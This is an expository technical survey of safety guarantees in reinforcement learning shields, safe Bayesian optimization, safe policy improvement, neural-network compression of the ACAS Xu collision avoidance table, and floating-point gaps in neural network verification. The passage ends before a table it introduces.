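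All three versions used tables to play a small Pacman game with a required safety probability of 99%. The exact version was safe in 99.7% of episodes and had a return of 0.995. The model-based version was safe in 98.4% of episodes, but its return was only 0.063, probably because its shield blocked most useful actions. The model-free version had a return of 0.912 but was safe in only 89.4% of episodes. Both learned versions met their limits on most of the smaller tasks.

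### A shield made of networks

For tasks with camera images, *RECREG* uses DreamerV3, a system that learns a network model of its environment and trains policies inside that model. Before each action, the shield samples 512 imagined futures of 30 or 50 steps, and a network predicts which of them contain a violation. The backup policy takes over if the network predicts violations in more than 1% of them. *RECREG* argues that the tabular results still hold if the learned model is accurate enough, but it doesn't show that the model is that accurate.

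Even a perfect model would not restore the guarantee. A budget of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps, and an upper bound of 10 on a probability is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. According to the paper, choosing the step budget freely "sacrifices the formal guarantees".

The number of samples, 512, is also too small. The paper's formula requires about 106,000 imagined futures for the listed approximation error of 0.01 and failure probability of 0.01. With 512, an action with a true risk of 2% passes the 1% test about 6% of the time.

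On three Safety Gym tasks, the shield still reduced the rate of violations by 89% to 96% compared with the same system without a shield, though returns fell by 22% to 62%. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm in these simulations.

### What "zero violations" requires of a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic result about safety filters, which do the same job as shields but usually work with continuous states. An agent that trains and runs with a perfect filter never fails, and it can still learn to perform as well as the best policy that never fails.

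A perfect filter meets two conditions in every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The action it passes on always keeps the agent within this set of states, and it never changes an action that would already do so. Safety follows almost immediately from the first condition. The new part of the theorem is about performance and needs both conditions.

Oh and colleagues had to approximate the filter in their experiments with a simulated car because the car has more than 40 observation variables. They trained one network to estimate the safety value of each state and another to take evasive action. A filter that relied on the estimated values reduced violations but did not eliminate them. They attribute the remaining violations to approximation error.

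They also built a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by the evasive policy. It allows the action only if the car reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. With this filter they recorded no violations on either of two tasks, in five training runs each of 100,000 or 150,000 steps.

A car that has stopped stays safe in these tasks, so every action the filter allows comes with a tested way to escape. If the network's evasive policy is poor, fewer actions pass the test, so its errors make the car more cautious rather than less safe. This holds only if the simulated future matches the real one, which is easy to arrange when the car being controlled is also simulated. The method also needs a state that is known to be safe forever, and an aircraft in flight can't reach one by stopping.

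The performance theorem doesn't cover a filter that is too cautious, because such a filter changes some safe actions. The filtered policies still earned at least as much as the unfiltered ones.

Another common filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) takes the set of safe actions as given and assumes that it is convex, so that the nearest safe action is unique. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its safe steering angles form two separate ranges. A designer can safely keep one range and discard the other, although this rules out some safe angles. But if the remaining range contains an unsafe angle, the filter will let that angle through.

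Markgraf and colleagues mainly study how the projection affects learning. Suppose the highest safe speed is 10. Proposals of 11 and 50 both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor 11 over 50. They call this action aliasing. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient that should move the proposal from 50 toward 10 disappears. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Without it, a network that has never exceeded the limit under the filter may still be proposing 50, so its safety record applies only to the network and filter combined.

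### Tuning a machine with valid error bars

Engineers often tune a controller by trying settings on the real machine, where a bad setting can cause damage. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting while trying only settings x whose performance f(x) stays above a safety threshold h. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

SafeOpt models performance f as a Gaussian process, which gives each setting x a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that is smaller near settings already tried. The algorithm treats μ − βσ and μ + βσ as lower and upper bounds on f. It starts from settings known to be safe and uses a limit L on how steeply f can change. It adds a neighbouring setting to the safe set if the lower bound at a safe setting is high enough that f can't fall below the safety threshold h between the two. It then tries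 the most uncertain safe setting among those that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set.

With probability 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, provided that β is large enough for the bounds to hold everywhere and at every step. One valid choice is

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) ).

Here R measures the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K contains the assumed similarities, defined by a kernel, between the settings tried so far. The norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is relative to the kernel and is larger for functions with big or rapid changes. The proof does not treat f as random, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that even an adversary could choose f, as long as its norm stays within the assumed bound.

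Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced this formula with a heuristic, often a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. The formula never gives a β below the norm, so a function with a norm of 10 requires a β of at least 10. To test a constant β of 2, they generated 100 random functions with that norm and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the function went outside the supposed bounds somewhere in 27% of data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the constant worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

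They then ran the optimization itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The table also includes LoSBO, their proposed fix. Final performance is the algorithm's improvement over the safety threshold, as a share of the maximum possible improvement.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
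| SafeOpt, formula with norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, formula with norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, formula with norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The average of 3.95% is misleading for someone tuning one machine, because that person faces a single unknown function, and more than a quarter of runs were unsafe on the worst function tested. The valid formula prevented violations when the norm was correct, but almost a third of the runs could not start exploring. Doubling the norm as a precaution prevented more than two thirds of the runs from starting.

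The guarantee also depends on the kernel. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues used the valid formula and the correct norm, but with a kernel suited to a function that changes four times as gradually as f. On one function, 943 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

Nobody knows the norm for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Measurements alone can't supply one either, because f could have a narrow spike between the settings tried. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while it depends on such a bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points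 out that the algorithm has no formal guarantee if the user just picks a fixed value for the bound.

*PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, which removes the need to guess it in advance. It also treats the norm as a local quantity, which allows bolder exploration in smooth regions. But the algorithm has to collect the data safely before it has a reliable estimate. Fiedler and colleagues raise the same objection to estimating the slope limit L from data.

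LoSBO avoids the norm by taking the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Suppose a setting has a measured performance of y, the noise is at most E, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the performance at any setting a distance d away is at least

y − E − L d,

and LoSBO adds that setting to the safe set if this number is at least h. For example, with h = 5, y = 8, E = 0.5 and L = 2, every setting within a distance of 1.25 is safe. The Gaussian process only decides which of the safe settings to try next. If its error bars are too narrow, the search may be less efficient, but it can't become unsafe.

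This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. Both are easier to interpret than the norm, and engineers can sometimes derive them from physics or accurate simulations. But in the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which would be impossible on a real machine. The absence of violations in the table therefore confirms the proof but does not test whether engineers can choose L well. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best setting it can safely reach.

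### Improving a policy from old records

Engineers may have years of records from an existing controller, such as one for a gas turbine, but no permission to experiment. Safe policy improvement uses these records to find a new policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the old one. "Safe" here is relative to the old policy, so if the old policy is dangerous, the new one can be too.

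SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If a pair occurs m times or fewer, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. For the other pairs, the new policy can favor whichever actions look best in a model estimated from the records.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, restate the guarantee for tables. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the old one's in any state by at most

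(4V / (1 − γ)) √( (2/m) ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where V is the largest possible size of a value. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this is less than 2V, the largest loss that is possible at all, only if m is above about 250,000. Limiting the loss to a tenth of V takes an m of about 100 million. With thresholds that high, SPIBB would copy the old policy almost everywhere unless the records were enormous.

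Because camera images almost never repeat, deep versions replace counts with pseudo-counts, which also include observations of similar states. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between states. In the example of the two cells, suppose A and B are close together and the records contain 100 cases of "left" in A. The pseudo-count for "left" in B may then be 80, although nobody has tried it there and it is unsafe. SPIBB would treat "left" in B as well tested and no longer keep its probability the same as in the old policy.

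The deep version of SPIBB nevertheless did well in a simulated navigation task. With a threshold of at least 8, it improved on the old policy both on average and in the worst 10% of runs. Ordinary deep Q-learning from the same kind of records made the policy much worse on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. The theorem can't explain SPIBB's success, because at a threshold of 8 its bound is too loose to guarantee anything, even with a table of 100 states.

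Sometimes the old policy is also unknown, for example because human operators made the decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates it from the records, so the fallback becomes a fitted approximation too. The estimated policies performed worse than the real one. When a softer version of SPIBB used an estimate that performed one point worse than the real policy, it lost less than 0.1 points compared with using the real policy.

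### A false assumption in a safety proof

This softer version, Soft-SPIBB, lets the new policy change any action's probability but limits the total change in each state. Each change is weighted by the action's error bar, which is proportional to 1/√N for an action with N records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* presents a safety proof for tables and acknowledges that there is none for networks. According to Scholl and colleagues, two later papers repeated the claim that the method is provably safe.

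Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof depends on a false assumption, that the expected error bar at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current one. In their counterexample, the starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the starting state has N records, the final states have an average of N/n each, so the average error bar at the next step is at least √n times as large as the current one.

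The assumption fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ, where n is the number of final states and γ is the discount factor. If γ is above about 0.71, two final states are enough, so a single coin toss violates the assumption. This kind of branching is common in real problems, and it leaves fewer records for each outcome.

The example shows that the published proof doesn't apply to many ordinary problems, and it leaves open how safe Soft-SPIBB is in them. It doesn't show that the algorithm causes harm, because with only one action available, the new policy has to be identical to the old one.

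To repair the proof, Scholl and colleagues required the new policy's choices in every state to be at least as good on average as the old policy's, according to the estimated model. They proved that the resulting algorithms, called Adv-Soft-SPIBB, are safe in the tabular setting. Their tests of the guarantees showed that useful bounds require huge amounts of data.

On their two benchmarks, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another of their variants, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no safety proof. The original SPIBB also has a variant without a proof that performed better than the proved one. That variant lets the new policy make rarely recorded actions less likely, but not more likely. An engineer who picks the best performer in either comparison therefore gives up the guarantee even before a network replaces the table.

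## An exact table replaced by a neural network in aircraft collision avoidance

Designers of an aircraft collision avoidance system computed a table that was too large to install, so they trained neural networks to imitate it. Researchers have since measured how closely such networks match their tables, proved some versions safe, and found encounters in which another version steers an aircraft into danger.

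The US Federal Aviation Administration initiated ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which tells an aircraft how to avoid another, called the intruder. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories such as "do not descend". ACAS Xu tells drones which way to turn.

### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. Its state consists of the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Dynamic programming gives each advisory a score in each state, weighing the risk of a near-collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts. A near-collision means that the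 aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out its grid where the scores change little, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that this is still too large for existing avionics, where anything below 120 megabytes would be small enough. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

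The thinned table is the ideal only in relation to the networks that approximate it. It is itself an approximation, because the system uses the scores of the nearest grid point and real encounters almost never fall exactly on one.

### Training networks to make the same choice

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways to shrink the table. One merged sections with nearly identical scores, and the other trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network needed a thousandth of the table's storage.

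The best two advisories often have almost the same score, so a small error can reverse their order. With ordinary squared error as the training loss, the network gave the same turn advisory as the table in only 72–74% of the states where the table calls for a turn. The researchers therefore penalized errors more heavily if they could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a version of this loss. If e is the network's score minus the table's, the loss is:

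- e² if the best advisory's score is too high or another's is too low
- c(e² + |e|) if the score of an advisory other than the best is too high
- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if the best advisory's score is too low

N is the number of advisories, and c is 40. With five advisories, scoring the best one too low by 1 incurs a penalty of 320, while scoring it too high by 1 incurs a penalty of 1.

With an earlier loss of this kind, agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, a 2.4-megabyte network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million. Overall agreement is higher than agreement on turns because the network matches the table more often where the table advises no turn.

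This network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation ends. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0147% with the table and 0.0185% with the first set of small networks.

Julian and colleagues traced the increase to a sudden jump in the table's scores, which the network blurred. The jump comes from a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output by formula, which reduced the probability to 0.0156%.

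The other cause was the loss function, which had widened the gap between the score of the best advisory and the scores of the others. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and with the wider gap these adjustments changed the choice less often than they did with the table. Training the network on the choices the table makes after adjustment lowered the probability to 0.0145%, practically the same as the table's.

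The networks sometimes avoided near-collisions that the table didn't, which Julian and colleagues attribute to smoother behaviour between grid points. On average, compression did no measurable harm in these simulations.

### One advisory and a whole encounter

A set of 45 such networks, trained on an early version of the table, has become a standard test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes it. Programs have 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, some of which took days or never finished when researchers first tried them. The checks cover ten properties, one of which requires the networks to command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

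These are open-loop properties, which restrict the network's output for a given set of inputs at a single moment. Closed-loop verification checks whether the aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter, as the network's advisories move the drone and the new positions become the next inputs.

Open-loop properties don't guarantee closed-loop safety, and Julian and Kochenderfer call them "only sanity checks". Suppose a network alternates between weak left and weak right every second. It always commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, so it satisfies the property above. But the turns cancel out, and the drone flies into the intruder.

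*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) aimed to verify the 45 networks in closed loop. According to a later review, this and similar efforts covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting positions.

### Proofs for the open-source systems

Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified open-source systems. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and its networks agree with its table in 97.9% of cases. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and its networks agree with its table in 94.9% of cases.

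To verify the networks, Julian and Kochenderfer divide the encounters into small cells. A verifier finds every advisory that the networks could issue in each cell. They then treat each of those advisories as possible throughout the cell and compute which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeat this until the set of reachable cells stops changing or includes a near-collision. These simplifications can add possible paths but never remove real ones, so the method is sound.

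The method proved, using 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours, that HorizontalCAS always keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof assumes that the drone flies at exactly 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly, the proof failed. They then lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks, which allowed deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but produced more alerts.

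The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies level, and it tolerates vertical accelerations that differ from the expected ones by up to 5 feet per second squared. The guarantee failed for pilots who take up to three seconds to respond. The network could repeatedly advise a descent and then reverse the advice because the aircraft was still climbing on an older advisory. A rule against repeated reversals restored the guarantee. This fault appears only over several seconds, so open-loop checks wouldn't find it.

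None of these proofs depends on the networks agreeing with the table. They apply directly to the fitted networks, which would be just as safe under the stated conditions if the table had never existed.

### Near-collisions under ideal conditions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop safety of the 45 benchmark networks across their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant responses, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least pass under these conditions.

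Their method works backwards from near-collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets by position, heading, speed and last advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which a network really issues the required advisory.
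4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system doesn't intervene.

If every set can be traced back until no earlier states remain, the system is safe as long as it rounds its inputs in the same way. If a path leads back to a starting position outside the 10-mile range, the encounter can be replayed with the original networks and no rounding. Within a minute, Bak and Tran found encounters that still ended in near-collisions when replayed this way.

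They describe four of them in detail. In one, a drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and if neither aircraft turned, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. The networks turn the drone back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to about 250 feet.

In another case, the networks command a right turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still end up about 310 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented this. According to the positions and speeds in their trace, a weak left turn begun in the same second instead would have kept the drone more than 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

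In the third failure, a drone flies at 964 feet per second. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they lose vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

In the fourth case, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near-collision, the networks switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and its direction in the networks' input jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the failure.

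Ordinary simulation would rarely find such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was closing. Nearly all the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. Even in 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the fastest drone in a near-collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision with the drone flying at 882.

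Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. With rounded inputs, the networks are safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They are also safe at the pair of speeds used in the HorizontalCAS proof, 200 and 185 feet per second. A guarantee for one pair of speeds is therefore weak evidence of safety at others. Bak and Tran suggest that the deployed system also round its inputs, so that the proof applies to it.

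### Is compression to blame?

These encounters prove that the compressed system is unsafe. Bak and Tran did not show that compression made it unsafe, which would require running the original table in the same encounters and finding that it keeps the aircraft apart.

The fourth encounter is the most likely to reflect a compression error. Directions of −180 and +180 degrees describe the same position, so a correctly computed table should have nearly the same scores for both. But a network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range and has to learn that they are equivalent. The HorizontalCAS networks in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof avoid this problem for the intruder's position because they use x and y coordinates instead of an angle and a distance.

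The other cases are harder to judge. The left turn would have prevented one of the near-collisions, but the table may also have favoured the right turn, because it is optimized for intruders that may change course and allows some risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

An uncompressed table can also fail. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the table for airliners in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They used a theorem prover to determine the positions in which each vertical advisory is safe, assuming perfect sensors and an intruder with constant velocity. They then compared the table's advisories with these safe regions and found situations where following the table could lead to a near-collision.

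This was a different table, and the check was strict because it allowed for slow pilot reactions and rejected any advisory that was not safe indefinitely, even if the system would have changed it in time. Still, the result means that nobody can assume the ACAS Xu table would have been safe in Bak and Tran's encounters, so it is unknown how much of the danger comes from compression.

### Storing the exceptions

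A safety net makes the compressed system agree with the table by storing the table's advisory for every state where the network's advisory differs. In flight, the system first checks whether the current state is among these exceptions and uses the network only if it isn't. The system therefore matches the table even if the network is inaccurate, but a less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions.

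*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced this design in 2021. Its method used formal verification to compare the network with the table throughout small boxes of states, and stored every box where it could not confirm agreement. But the paper tested only one pair of speeds and only aircraft with no vertical separation left.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published open-source safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored all the errors:

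| System | Correct without the net | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte. VerticalCAS needs far more space because an error rate of 2.23% on its grid of about 36 million points leaves more than 800,000 exceptions. Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

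Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 gibibytes that a table-based ACAS X would need. This overstates the savings because their systems are much smaller than ACAS X and store only the best advisory at each point, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, which is smaller than the safety net in both cases. The researchers estimate that a denser format would shrink the VerticalCAS net to about 20 MiB, but the list would also shrink, to about 17 MiB, if it used half a byte per point, which is enough for nine advisories.

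Safety nets might still save memory for a table the size of the real one, but this study doesn't show it. The authors estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would require about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. Storing only the best advisory also wouldn't be enough for the real system, which averages scores over several possible states when its sensor readings are uncertain and combines them when there are several intruders.

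The guarantee of perfect agreement holds only at grid points. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one, so it also loses the smoother behaviour that may have helped the original networks avoid some near-collisions. The 2021 design covers whole boxes but was applied to a much smaller set of conditions.

Even perfect agreement with the table would not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. In the HorizontalCAS version Christensen and colleagues used, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Julian and Kochenderfer's method could not verify their networks at equal speeds, partly because its simplifications allowed the intruder to come closer than it really could. A safety net doesn't show whether the table is safe at equal speeds, and it would preserve any dangerous advisory in the table.

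The table also depends on its model of how aircraft move. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the intruder flies straight half the time and otherwise turns left or right at 1 degree per second. If real intruders turn more sharply, the table's scores may be wrong, and a safety net will exactly reproduce the advisories based on them.

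## A network proved safe and the program that runs

The proofs for HorizontalCAS cover its fitted networks rather than its table. But most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs a network rounds nearly every intermediate result. The program can therefore give an answer that the verified function never gives.

Researchers have studied this gap mainly in classifiers, which compute a score for each class and pick the highest. A classifier is robust at an image x with radius ε if it picks the same class for every image within distance ε of x. A sound verifier never falsely reports robustness, and a complete one also confirms robustness wherever it holds. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so complete verifiers are slow. Incomplete verifiers save time by using loose bounds, so they fail to confirm some robust images.

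### How rounding changes a sum

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the problem with a short sum:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

Single precision, the usual 32-bit format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, and 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

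A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, the standard file format for verifiers, doesn't specify the order. Two programs can therefore implement the same file correctly but round differently and produce different outputs.

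Rounding can also break a property that is obvious in exact arithmetic. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in single precision. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at about 15.000003 it is 0.93749994, because the denominator rounds up.

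### Refuting a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration that such errors can invalidate safety proofs. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and another on small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each, they took 32 images at which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had verified the classifier as robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could barely confirm robustness, then searched for a nearby image that the running program classified differently.

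They repeated this with five standard implementations of the networks' convolutional layers and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation that trades accuracy for speed failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the most reliable one failed in 8. The weights and the verifier's claims were the same for all five.

The darkened images lie almost exactly on the boundary of what the verifier can confirm, which ordinary images rarely do. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the digits. It confirmed 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones, so it was conservative enough to resist this attack. They could make it fail only by also choosing the network's weights and architecture.

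Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, as a remedy for rounding error. Their reason is that the extra radius has no fixed relation to the size of the error, which an adversary can increase by scaling the network's scores.

### The network as deployed

Szász and colleagues define the deployed network as a mathematical object separate from the theoretical network. For an input x, the theoretical network has one output, f(x), while the deployed network has a set, r(x; E), of all outputs that can occur in the environment E. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the possible orders of operations. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain f(x), and practically sound if they always contain all of r(x; E).

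The sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, computed in single precision, shows that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounds them outwards. If the verifier works from left to right, no step needs rounding, and both bounds equal the exact value, 1. But a program that adds 1 to 2²⁴ before subtracting will output 0, which is outside those bounds. If the verifier had used the same order as the program, its bounds would have been 0 and 2, which cover both results.

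Szász and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for every standard floating-point format and rounding mode, provided the environment allows every order of addition. The more advanced bounding methods they examined have the same weakness, because for simple sums they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

A verifier can regain soundness by following the exact order and precision of the program's arithmetic, if these are fixed and known. If the order varies, the verifier has to find one that gives the most extreme result. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always produce that result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

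People can build networks that behave normally in one computing environment and differently in another. Szász and colleagues tested eight leading verifiers on four such networks. All eight detected the problem in one network, and four detected it in a second, which the researchers attribute to luck. All eight missed it in the other two. One of those two was 98.11% accurate at one numerical precision and 0.11% accurate at another. The other behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, so the verifiers' failure on it is only theoretical so far. Because these networks were built to fool verifiers, the tests don't show how often verifiers are wrong about ordinary networks.

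### Certificates with room to spare

Lipschitz certification is a fast, incomplete way to confirm robustness. Suppose the winning class leads a rival by a margin of 2, and this margin can change by at most 5 per unit of distance between images. Within a radius of 0.3 it can fall by at most 1.5, so the winner stays ahead. In general, the certifier checks for every rival that

m(x) > Lε,

where m(x) is the margin at image x and L is the Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the margin can change. To calculate L, the certifier multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The product is usually too large, because a single difference rarely gets the maximum stretch in every layer. This makes the method conservative.

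In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a robustness certifier and proved its code correct. They had found serious bugs in an earlier certifier. On a model with manipulated weights, it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. Their own certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but they acknowledge that their proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

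Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the method's conservatism is not enough to absorb the network's rounding errors, because the safety allowance Lε shrinks with the radius while the rounding errors don't. Murray collected 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Changes this small have no practical importance, but the counterexamples refute the guarantee as stated.

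Murray then searched for counterexamples at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. On the naturally trained models, the search found no counterexamples for any certified test image. When Murray chose the weights adversarially, it found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images on MNIST (0.25%), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and their certificates looked almost the same as before.

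### Bounding the rounding error separately

Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far the program's outputs can be from the exact network's.

The bound grows from layer to layer:

D(k) = α(k) D(k − 1) + β(k), with D(0) = 0.

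D(k) is the largest possible error after layer k. The layer stretches incoming errors as well as its input, so the factor α(k) is slightly more than the most the layer can stretch its input. The term β(k) covers the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size and number of the values it adds. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

These bounds give two limits on the error in the margin, E₁ at the image x itself and E₂ at any image within the radius. If the program computes a margin of m̂(x), its margin at every nearby image is at least

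m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂.

The exact margin at x can be lower than the computed margin by up to E₁. Moving to a nearby image can reduce the exact margin by up to Lε, and rounding there can lower the computed margin by up to another E₂. If the computed margin at x is still positive for every rival class after subtracting all three terms, the program picks the same class throughout the radius.

The formula for rounding errors holds for any order of addition within a layer, so the certifier doesn't have to search for the worst one. Covering every order makes the bound loose when precision is low. For a sum of 3,072 products, as the first layer requires for CIFAR-10 images, the bound on the error is about 0.02% of the products' combined size in single precision and about 350% in half precision, a 16-bit format. The method certifies no images in half precision, although it loses none in double precision.

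The table shows the share of test examples that each model classifies correctly and the certifier confirms as robust. The bounds in the last column are tighter because they use measurements from a double-precision run before deployment.

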